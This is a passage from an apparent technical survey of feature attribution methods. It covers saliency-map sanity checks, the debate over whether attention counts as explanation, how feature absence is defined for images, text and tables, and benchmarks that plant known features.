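These experiments show that guided backpropagation responds to training in some cases. Deng and colleagues summarise an earlier theoretical result as proof that the method merely recovers the input image, but that summary is too broad given the espresso example. Yona and Greenfeld's criterion is easy to meet, however, because it averages over tasks. A method can pass by responding to the model on one artificial task even if it does not do so on ordinary photographs, which would still be a problem for a developer who uses such photographs. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the revised test may be too weak to separate existing methods.

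Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that model and data mattered in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. With random weights, Integrated Gradients kept the outline of the picture in an image network, but its scores for words in BERT became unrelated to the originals. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and adding up their scores lets positive and negative values cancel, so Integrated Gradients' multiplication by the input leaves little trace in the total. The text and image experiments therefore differed in data, architecture and the final summing. The image result also changed when the researchers left out the multiplication.

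Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method that returned random numbers would do very well on the randomisation test, because statistically unrelated maps get the best possible result on a standard measure of image similarity. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on this test but clearly better when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed. They also point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should stay blank there. This is a good defence of maps that change little after partial randomisation, but it doesn't explain guided backpropagation's result for fully random networks.

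None of these critics rejects the principle that scores must depend on the model. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) offers two corrected versions of the test, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, still lists the original test among the standard metrics, and papers on new methods still report its results. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.28 between maps from a trained network and a fully random one. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for its own LRP variant after randomising three layers, but cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the idea to descriptions of a language model's internal features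 and finds that a common way of grading them gives similar scores for trained and random models.

The test is now used to identify possible problems, not to settle whether a method is sound. Low similarity rules out very little, while high similarity needs an explanation, which may be an insensitive method, an easy task or trained layers that were left intact.

### The debate over attention

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces the dispute over whether attention weights are feature attributions. They look like attributions because each word gets a positive weight and the weights add up to 1. Jain and Wallace opened the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and found no consistent correlation. The model's output also often stayed nearly the same when they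 shuffled the weights or replaced them with very different ones chosen to preserve it. In one example, a model reads that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, then has to answer "Where is Sandra?" Moving the attention from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's hardly changed the output.

An attention layer outputs $\sum_i A_i v_i$, where $A_i$ is the weight on word $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. If two words have the same value vector, any amount of weight can move between them without changing the layer's output.

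Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They set aside datasets on which a model with fixed, equal weights did about as well as one with learned attention, since attention can't explain a model's predictions where the model doesn't need it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, which doesn't show that any single model would behave that way. They then trained a whole model to match the original predictions with different attention. It succeeded, but its weights stayed closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's altered weights had. A simpler network performed better with the original weights than with this model's weights, so the originals contained some useful information about the task.

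The two sides partly used different standards. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same output. This is a serious objection if the weights are supposed to measure influence on the output. It is a weaker objection if they are supposed to describe one step of the calculation, because the model did use those particular weights.

Chaszczewicz reports that Serrano and Smith later reversed a model's decision more easily by removing words with high gradients than words with high attention. Vashishth and colleagues replied that all these experiments used a single type of language task, and found attention more informative in other types. Neely and colleagues questioned the first comparison of attention with gradients altogether, because agreement with gradients supports attention only if gradients are right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* recommends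 measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

The dispute is unresolved, but more recent work gives raw attention a smaller role. A study by You and colleagues included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers. Its correlation with single-word removal was below 0.1 on both sets of reviews. On the cumulative deletion test, it did better than Integrated Gradients on both sets but worse than the LRP versions, which also use the value vectors and the other layers.

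### Where methods start to disagree

For a linear model, $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, most of these arguments disappear. As in the linear loan model, the gradient gives the coefficient $w_i$, and the other methods, DeepLIFT included, multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$. Anyone who knows the baseline can convert one answer into the other. (The formula that Adebayo and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients in this case has a stray factor of one half.)

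When the function curves or its features interact, attributions depend on where a method measures the slope and how it shares credit, as the car example showed. If the network has units with thresholds, layer-by-layer methods can also give different attributions from the other methods, and different attributions for two equivalent networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) notes that methods that agree on linear models differ on non-linear ones. The differences can be large. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

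Nearly all feature attribution methods do well on linear models, so success there does little to distinguish one method from another. The choice of method matters more for richer model classes, even if each method's definition stays the same.

### Training the same architecture again

An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives the same scores after retraining if the model still computes the same function, but retraining usually produces a different function. Suppose a table contains the same column twice, and a linear model learns by gradient descent, adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its error. Each step changes the two columns' weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. If the weights have to add up to 1, a start at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a start at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).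 The two models are different functions that agree on all real data, where the columns are identical, but their gradients rank the columns in opposite orders. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for DeepLIFT, whose scores for duplicate features have the same ratio as the features' weights. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values also give scores in this ratio.

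Near-duplicate features cause a milder version of this when the training data change. For example, a linear regression might have 1,000 training examples, two features with true weights of 0.5 each, and a standard deviation of 1 for the noise and each feature. If the features are independent, each fitted weight varies by about 0.03 from one sample to the next. If their correlation is 0.99, each weight varies by about 0.22, but the sum of the weights varies by only about 0.03. A score for either feature alone is therefore unreliable, but a score for the pair would be stable.

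For deep networks, the experiments above cover only extreme cases. Adebayo and colleagues retrained networks on random labels, and the gradients changed substantially, but the task had changed too. Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained similar predictions with different attention, but they had trained the model to make its attention differ. Neither result measures how far scores move when a developer changes only the random seed. The ranking theorem of Caraker and colleagues doesn't measure this either, because it only assumes that retraining can reverse an order.

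### The reach of the input–output function

An account of attribution that uses only $f$, a baseline and an input can cover any question about what the model's output would be for other inputs, including most questions that applicants, auditors and physicians ask about a deployed model. Implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement for these questions, and a method that violates it can credit features that have no effect on the output.

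An account restricted to the original function can't predict what happens when someone alters the model. If an engineer removes the last ReLU from the two small networks, the first outputs −1 at $(0, 0)$ and the second outputs 0. Answering questions about repairing, compressing or editing a network therefore requires knowing its internals, though the answers are often scores for components rather than input features.

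A single trained function does not show what the same training procedure would have produced with another seed or sample. A scientist can address this by averaging scores over retrained models. The average depends on the learning algorithm, but the attribution rule applied to each model is the same and does not refer to that algorithm.

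## Images, text and tables: what counts as a feature and as its absence

An attribution rule that works across different models might still have to change with the type of data. A theory that covers pixels, words and incomes has to specify which units receive scores, what it means for a unit to be absent, and how units combine to produce an output. The answers differ so much between images, text and tables that influence may mean something different in each.

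### Images

A single pixel carries little meaning, and its neighbours usually have nearly the same colour, so removing it often barely changes a network's output. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "eye" if at least one of four neighbouring pixels is dark, and 0 otherwise. If all four are dark, single-feature removal gives each pixel a score of 0, because the other three keep the output at 1. Removing the whole group changes the output to 0, so the group scores 1. The Shapley value gives each pixel 1/4.

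The usual remedy is to score regions. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) groups adjacent pixels with similar colour and texture, gives each group one score, and argues that this makes the scores more stable. The grouping assumes that all pixels in a group affect the prediction in the same way. This seems reasonable for a patch of sky but less so for a panda, whose face would be split into several groups because its fur changes colour.

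Whether grouping matters depends on the method. With Integrated Gradients, a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, because all the pixels move together along the same straight line. Shapley values don't always add up this way. In the product of three features, each feature got 1/3, but if two of them form a single unit, that unit gets 1/2, not 2/3. Anyone computing Shapley scores therefore has to choose the units first.

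Absence is harder to define, because every pixel in a photograph has a colour. With Integrated Gradients, a black baseline gives the black parts of a killer whale a score of zero, as it did the black background of the handwritten digits. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares several alternatives. One replaces each pixel with the colour furthest from it, so that no pixel scores zero by default, but the result still shows what was in the picture, like a photographic negative. Blurring is closer to what people mean by missing information, but it gives edges higher scores, because a pixel inside a uniform area hardly changes. Random noise can match a pixel's colour by chance.

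Averaging over many baselines reduces that last problem. Expected gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training images. A black pixel can then get a score, because most training images have a different colour there. Sturmfels and colleagues concluded that each baseline contains an assumption about what missing information is, and they didn't find a best one.

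A generative model can also fill a removed region with something plausible. If it replaces a dog's owner with grass, the comparison is close to what most people would have in mind. If it has to replace one of the dog's ears, it will probably draw another, because the rest of the dog implies one, so the original ear will score close to zero. Infilling therefore measures what a region adds to its surroundings, much as the conditional value function does.

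Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for a baseline that removes information without producing images unlike those the network was trained on. They measured the removal of information by how far the network's outputs fell, and the unfamiliarity of an altered image by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest ordinary image. None of the existing baselines they tested did well on both measures, and infilling didn't solve the problem either. They propose using an artificial image that activates none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but what counts as absence then differs from network to network, which makes their scores harder to compare.

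The replacement can also push a network's predictions towards particular classes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs. With half the patches black, the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They also ran LIME with eight replacement colours and found that the patches it ranked highest for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would.

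A vision transformer processes an image as a list of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out. Its predictions remained sensible even with large parts of the image gone. Dropping patches leaves no replacement colour for LIME's explanations to vary with, so their consistency doesn't prove that this is the right way to represent a missing feature. The comparison does suggest that much of the trouble with black patches comes from the network rather than from images themselves.

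### Text

Words carry more meaning than pixels, but language models read *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hiding part of a text can change how it divides into tokens. A token's score means little if the token no longer exists once its neighbours are hidden. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes an extreme case in DNA, which some models read much like text. One model's tokenizer, which joins common runs of letters, divided stretches of 512 letters into about 112 tokens on average. With 20 letters masked there were 142 tokens, and with 300 masked there were 446.

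People do delete words from text, but deletion can leave odd sentences, such as "This movie great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). If the output changes, the cause may be the lost word or the broken grammar. Deleting a word also moves every later word one place earlier, which can affect the output because language models use word positions.

Many researchers therefore put a special token in the gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, and states that this removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. Whether it does depends on whether the model has learned to treat the mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked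 words, so the mask comes to represent "no information at this position". Ordinary language models, which predict the next token, are not trained this way. When *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested a general-purpose Gemma model, inputs with masked or erased words were often unlike its normal data. This was much less of a problem for models trained specifically for the task.

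The choice of special token also matters. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. A hundred mask tokens gave 0.07, close to the neutral value of zero, while a hundred padding tokens gave 1.12. A single mask token gave 1.36 and a single padding token 1.40, so neither was neutral for very short texts. Under completeness, the words' attributions sum to the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline, so a baseline that isn't neutral shifts that total.

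Another option is to have a language model write a natural replacement. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, such edits kept the text in-distribution for the Gemma model. But the replacement has its own meaning, so the comparison is between two words rather than between a word and its absence.

### "Not good" under two removal rules

A sentiment model might give "good" a value of 1 and "bad" a value of −1, ignore "very", and reverse the sign after "not". "Not good" would then get −1, and any text without "good" or "bad" would get 0.

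Under deletion, removing "not" leaves "good", and the output is 1. Removing "good" leaves "not", and the output is 0. The other rule replaces an absent first word with "very" or "not", and an absent second word with "good" or "bad", each with equal probability. Under this rule, the average output is 0 when only one of the original words is present.

| Method | Deletion: "not", "good" | Replacement: "not", "good" |
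|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −1, 0 | −1/2, −1/2 |
| Single-feature removal | −2, −1 | −1, −1 |

With the Shapley value and deletion, "good" in "not good" scores 0 because it adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if "not" is already there. Replacement gives the two words equal shares of the negative score, because neither word alone indicates the sentiment. An editor who wants to know which word to cut should use deletion, since cutting "not" would leave "good". Replacement is better for someone who wants to know how much information each word gave the model.

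The two rules are more closely related than they look. If "very" fills the first gap with probability $p$, and "not" fills it otherwise, the Shapley scores are

$$a_{\text{not}} = -p, \qquad a_{\text{good}} = p - 1$$

This gives the equal split when $p = 1/2$ and the same scores as deletion when $p = 1$. So the blame "not" receives depends on how often whoever writes the explanation assumes that people say "very".

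Even under a fixed rule, a word's score depends on its context. Deletion gives "good" a Shapley score of 1 in "very good" but 0 in "not good". The two rules agree if "not good" counts as a single feature, because the phrase then scores −1 under both. But someone would have to know in advance which words belong together, and the score would no longer show which word caused the negative result.

Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence. If "bad" is the reference for "not good", the model outputs −1 for both, so the scores of any complete method would add up to zero. This result is useful only to someone who wants to know whether the model reacts to the wording apart from the meaning.

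### Preferences for positions and punctuation

Since words come in an order, an attribution method could favour certain places in a text as well as certain words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods for both tendencies. They generated texts of 20 random tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and trained ten versions each of BERT and its successor ModernBERT. For each of 1,000 test texts, they noted which token got the highest score. They then measured how far these top tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. These are the averages over the six methods:

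| Contents of the texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations generally depended less on position and more on token type than BERT's. The methods also differed greatly. On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position score of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients had 0.11 and 0.16. With ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favoured the start of these texts.

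In a second experiment, using real English, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences in all six possible orders and trained the models to detect statements about cause and effect. The models did this almost perfectly. If order made no difference, the top token should have fallen equally often in the first, second and third sentences. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last. For ModernBERT on the causal texts, the unevenness ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP.

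Kamp and colleagues expect this bias to come from the methods and not from the models, but their random texts don't establish that. A network trained on noise still computes some function, which may respond more strongly to the first token. A faithful method would then give that token a higher score, and the experiment would count the method as biased. The methods do give different results for the same networks, but a gradient and an Integrated Gradients score measure different things, so both could be accurate.

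They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased, and they cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are less reliable. This result is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from an even spread must also be far from most other methods.

### Text that a model writes

A sentiment classifier has one output to explain, but a chatbot makes a new prediction for every token of its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. So somebody has to choose which output to explain before running any attribution method.

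Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", Integrated Gradients gives much of it to "Le chien est", since those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both answers are correct, but a user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the second.

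Nguyen argues that an attribution for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. To see how much these choices matter, he applied Integrated Gradients to a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the model's own words got 29% of the total absolute score and the question got 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When only the prompt could receive credit, its tokens ranked differently, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63.

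Even the choice between a token's probability and its logarithm changed the ranking, with a correlation of only 0.47. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a line, and using the probability gives more weight to the stretches where the token is already likely. The rankings can therefore differ even though the two gradients are proportional at any single point and would rank the features identically there.

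Some of this disagreement may be numerical error. Nguyen's model sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the choice of experts can switch suddenly along the line from baseline to input, causing jumps that gradients don't capture. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the correct total by 47%. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%, but the scores then explained a slightly different function.

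In longer answers, the prompt can also influence a token indirectly, through tokens the model has already generated. Suppose the prompt describes 3 boxes of 4 apples and says that someone eats 2. The model writes "12" and then "10". If the "10" depends 80% on the "12" and 20% on the "2", a method that counts only direct influence from the prompt gives all the credit to the "2". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit for each generated token back to the tokens that produced it. If the "12" came equally from the "3" and the "4", those two get 40% each and the "2" gets 20%.

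Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows say how much each token depends directly on every earlier one. The total influence along all routes is then

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Walker and Ewetz report that this improved the faithfulness of existing methods, with average gains of up to 40%. To keep the sums stable, they set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This discards exactly the kind of score that Afchar and colleagues wanted for words that reverse a meaning, so a "not" in the prompt could never count against the answer.

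A simpler approach is to explain the whole answer at once. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log probability of the full sequence, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. It leaves out punctuation and formatting marks so that the scores concentrate on meaningful words. This makes the explanations easier to read but assumes that the model ignores such marks. In the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, the important features were words that nobody would have called meaningful.

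### Tables

Developers still have to decide what counts as a feature in a table, even though its columns already have names and units. Many models can't read categories directly, so developers often turn each category into a separate column that contains 1 or 0. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe a non-smoker whose low predicted risk of cancer has two apparent causes: "smoker = no" is 1 and "smoker = yes" is 0.

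To get one score for the whole feature, Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP scores of its columns. Shapley scores depend on how the input is divided into units, so this sum can differ from the score the feature would get as a single unit. Separate columns can also lead to impossible test cases. If a method draws values for "married" and "divorced" independently, some test cases will be people who are both. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids both problems, without changing the definition of influence, by treating the conversion as part of the model so that SHAP works only with the original column.

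How a number is represented can matter just as much. Hwang and colleagues kept a model fixed and replaced each person's age with the median of one of 12 age ranges. For one person, this lowered the SHAP score for age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases its rank changed by up to 20 places. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in a single category could reduce the score for race almost to zero. Hwang and colleagues warn that a lender could use such choices to hide discrimination.

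This happens partly because the question has changed. In their example, Ann, a loan applicant, is 30, which is unusually young among the applicants. Being "under 50" is not unusual, so comparing her with typical applicants leaves much less to explain. An auditor who wants to know whether Ann's age counted against her should insist on using her exact age.

Absence is often harder to define in a table than in an image, because each column needs its own definition. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, point out that a black pixel may represent missing information, but a zero in a column of category codes is one of the categories. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give it no importance.

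Haug and colleagues tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five tables of data, on subjects such as credit card fraud, spam and reoffending. They replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. No baseline was always best, but those that used average values from the data, or the original values plus some noise, generally did well. Baselines that drew each value at random from its whole permitted range often did no better than a random ranking of the features.

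Sturmfels and colleagues had found that random draws of that kind did well in a similar test on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that such draws produce unrealistic rows in tables, where columns have very different distributions. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different networks and ways of damaging the input, so the type of data may not fully explain the difference in results.

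Two details of their experiment show that some baselines carry over only loosely to tables. Blurring mixes a feature with its neighbours, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so they had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results. They had also rescaled the numerical columns to have an average of zero, so a baseline of zero meant an average value. Its good performance there is not evidence that zero would work for a column of raw blood sugar readings.

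### One definition with different settings

Someone who believes in a general theory can reply that all these cases are settings of one definition. In the removal framework of Covert and colleagues, for example, only the units and the removal rule have to differ between domains, and the rules even match up:

| Kind of absence | Image | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Black or grey patch | Mask or padding token | Zero or the column's average |
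| Random value from the data | Patch from another photo | Word from another text | Value from another row |
| Value that fits the rest | Infilled background | Word that a language model suggests | Value from a similar row |
| Nothing at all | Dropped patch | Deleted word | Empty cell |

The reply is correct but incomplete. The "not good" example supports it, because a single number $p$ connects two rules that look unrelated. But the framework doesn't determine $p$. Changing $p$ from 1/2 to 1 moves half of the blame from one word to the other, so two people who accept the framework but choose different values of $p$ will disagree about why the review is negative.

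The problem is worse when one model takes several kinds of data. To test explanations of a model that answers questions about pictures, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs regions of the image but replaces words in the question with padding tokens. Blurring removes only some of a region's information, whereas padding removes the word entirely. The measured effect of the image relative to the question therefore depends partly on the strength of the blur, and the framework provides no way to determine how much blur is equivalent to one missing word.

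Many differences between domains are nevertheless practical. They arise because models handle unfamiliar inputs badly, and better engineering can reduce these differences. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, then changes its output to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. For medical images, exam questions and tables, they measured how much removing features changed how often each class was predicted. A simple linear correction to each model's outputs consistently reduced this change in all three domains.

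But the correction also implies a definition of absence. Sridhar and colleagues train it to take the model's output on a damaged input and predict which class the model would have assigned to the intact one. Removing a feature then means making the best prediction from what remains, as with a conditional value function. Even a model's built-in handling of gaps isn't necessarily neutral. XGBoost, a popular method for tables, accepts empty cells, but on two of the three tables, leaving cells empty made the shift worse than filling them with averages.

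Neighbouring pixels, repeated words and correlated columns all let a model recover information lost when a feature is removed, so features need to be grouped in all three domains, most of all in images. The greater redundancy of images may partly explain why methods did worse on images than on tables in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, which altered one pixel at a time.

The conceptual differences concern what it means to compare an input with and without a feature. An applicant can leave a field empty and an editor can cut a word, but a camera records something at every point, so a "missing" part of a photograph must be either hidden from view or replaced with something else. With generated text, the user also has to decide what to explain. A better model would not settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the user wants to know.

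The type of data isn't enough to determine how to represent a feature's absence. In an image, plain background is an obvious replacement for a watermark, but a dog's ear has no obvious replacement. In tables, zero is an ordinary value for an applicant's number of previous loans but an impossible one for a living person's blood sugar.

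## Experiments with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real photograph or loan application, so when two methods disagree about one, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Researchers can instead build the data or the model so that they know the answer in advance, as Afchar and colleagues did for sufficiency. A method that gave the right answer for images, text and tables would be good evidence for a general theory, but so far none has. The tests also use different definitions of the right answer, so if different methods do best in different domains, the domains may have little to do with it.

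### Planted features

One test is to plant a feature that predicts the label, train a model, and check whether the scores highlight that feature, but the model may not use it. *AttributionLab* (2023) raises this objection to synthetic data and uses synthetic models as well. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores built into the data disagree with what the trained model does.

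Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found an early way to make a model rely on a known feature. They first reassign the labels, so that each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and gets the opposite one otherwise. No model's expected accuracy can exceed the larger of $r$ and $1-r$ if it uses only the original content. With $r = 1/2$, the original content is useless. They then add a feature such as a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark or its absence, so in a negative image the correct region includes the place where the watermark would have been.

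In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species, with a planted blur, brightness change, colour shift, noise pattern or watermark. In the 70% of runs that passed 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution score should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, placing an average of 69% of the score there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence.

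For text, Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When this was the second half, the informative articles got 12% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones about 13%. They also tested rationale models, which select a few words and classify the review from those alone. These models did almost perfectly on the first task, but often selected uninformative articles on the second.

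The attention result is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because the network processes the whole review in both directions before it applies attention. Its representation of "beer" can therefore contain information about a nearby "the". The result does refute the idea that attention weights are scores for the words themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tested how well methods uncover shortcuts in text classifiers, found that a method's settings also affect how well it does. Some settings that earlier work had dismissed did better than the ones that work had recommended.

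The planted-feature test defines a feature as important if the model can't reach its accuracy without it. Zhou and colleagues also expect everything else to score about zero, but that doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose the planted change is extra brightness in one corner. Some photographs are bright all over, so a good model might compare the corner with the rest of the picture. The rest would then be a suppressor variable, and a method that gave it a large score could be describing the model correctly.

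### Features that stand out anyway

A method can also pass a planted-feature test for the wrong reason. *Feature salience* trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Depending on the network, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training images, on half of each, or on none. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark.

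In images with the watermark, its pixels got about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. In images without it, the same area got about the average. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or balanced during training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. When the researchers stored the same pictures with 0 for white and 1 for black, two of the methods gave the watermark area less importance than they gave it in unmarked images. This is partly the black baseline problem again, because white had become the zero point.

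The paper concludes that the scores depend mostly on the image rather than the model. This slightly overstates the result, because watermarks did affect the networks trained without them. The area under these networks' ROC curve (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermarks should have received some importance.

### Tests that penalise suppressors

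In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) grade methods by the statistical association property, so they count any nonzero score for a feature unrelated to the target as a mistake.

The images are 8 by 8 pixels. The class determines a pattern in the two left-hand corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class covers the two upper corners. A linear model can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Each attribution method is scored by the probability that it ranks a relevant pixel above an irrelevant one, so guessing scores 0.5. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect, while the Pattern method came close to 1. Pattern was almost guaranteed to do well, because it is based on covariance, which is also what makes a pixel relevant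 in these data.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested sixteen methods on three types of model. They used harder images, in which a network has to recognise T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against a noisy background. Most methods did worse when the noise was smoothed, which correlates neighbouring pixels and so turns parts of the background into suppressors. When the shapes could also move and rotate, a plain edge detector beat nearly all of the methods. The results varied so much between problems and models that they declined to name a best method.

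One of their four problems also shows a limit of the definition. Every image contains both shapes, each either light or dark, and the class depends on whether they match. As with the stairway light switches, neither shape is important under the statistical association property. Clark and colleagues sensibly count both as important, but they wrongly state that the two definitions coincide here. So even a benchmark for images alone needed more than one definition of importance.

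For text, *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's summaries of classic books, each written in female, male and non-binary versions. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The model has to identify the version, and only the altered words carry information about it. Again, a feature counts as important if it is statistically related to the target.

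Of eight methods, Integrated Gradients put the largest share of its scores on the altered words for every version of BERT tested. Gradient × Input did best on a small attention network trained from scratch, so the best method depended on the model even within the same domain. No method beat a baseline that measures how each word varies with the label across the dataset. That baseline ignores the network, so a high grade on this benchmark is not evidence that a method's scores describe a particular model.

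The scores also depend on which words the network reacts to. Retraining BERT's embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, improved the scores although accuracy hardly changed (98.7% before, 99.8% after). If a pre-trained network still reacts to a name such as "Bella", a faithful method has to highlight the name, which lowers the method's score. The researchers accept that highlighting features related to the target is only one possible goal, and they don't expect any method to score perfectly.

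### Known effects in simulated tables

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, define the right answer as each feature's own contribution to the outcome. They simulate tables in which

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The correct score for feature $j$ is $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$. They train networks on the data and measure, for each feature, how strongly a method's scores correlate with the correct ones over 1,000 test rows.

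How the data were prepared made a large difference. Most methods did well when the numerical columns had an average of zero and each category had its own column. With a zero baseline, leaving the numbers unscaled or dividing them by their largest value made the scores worse and less stable, especially for curved effects. Replacing categories with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on also made the scores worse and less stable. Using each column's average as the baseline reversed much of this decline. Methods that average over many baselines, as SHAP does, were generally the most accurate for weak effects.

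The gradient inevitably did badly throughout. If a feature's effect is linear, its gradient is the same in every row, and a constant can't correlate with anything. Koenen and Wright then tested whether methods could pick out the ten features that mattered from a set of twenty. On this test, the gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects. Methods with a single baseline struggled, because even an important feature scores about zero in a row where its value is near the baseline.

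Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in baseline cause most of the disagreement between methods. This is true of their simulations, which contain no interactions. Without interactions, complete and linear methods that respect the dummy axiom can differ only by a constant that depends on the baseline, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Much of the agreement was therefore guaranteed, apart from errors in training the networks. Koenen and Wright leave interactions, which cause the disagreement in the car example, to future work.

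### One framework in three domains

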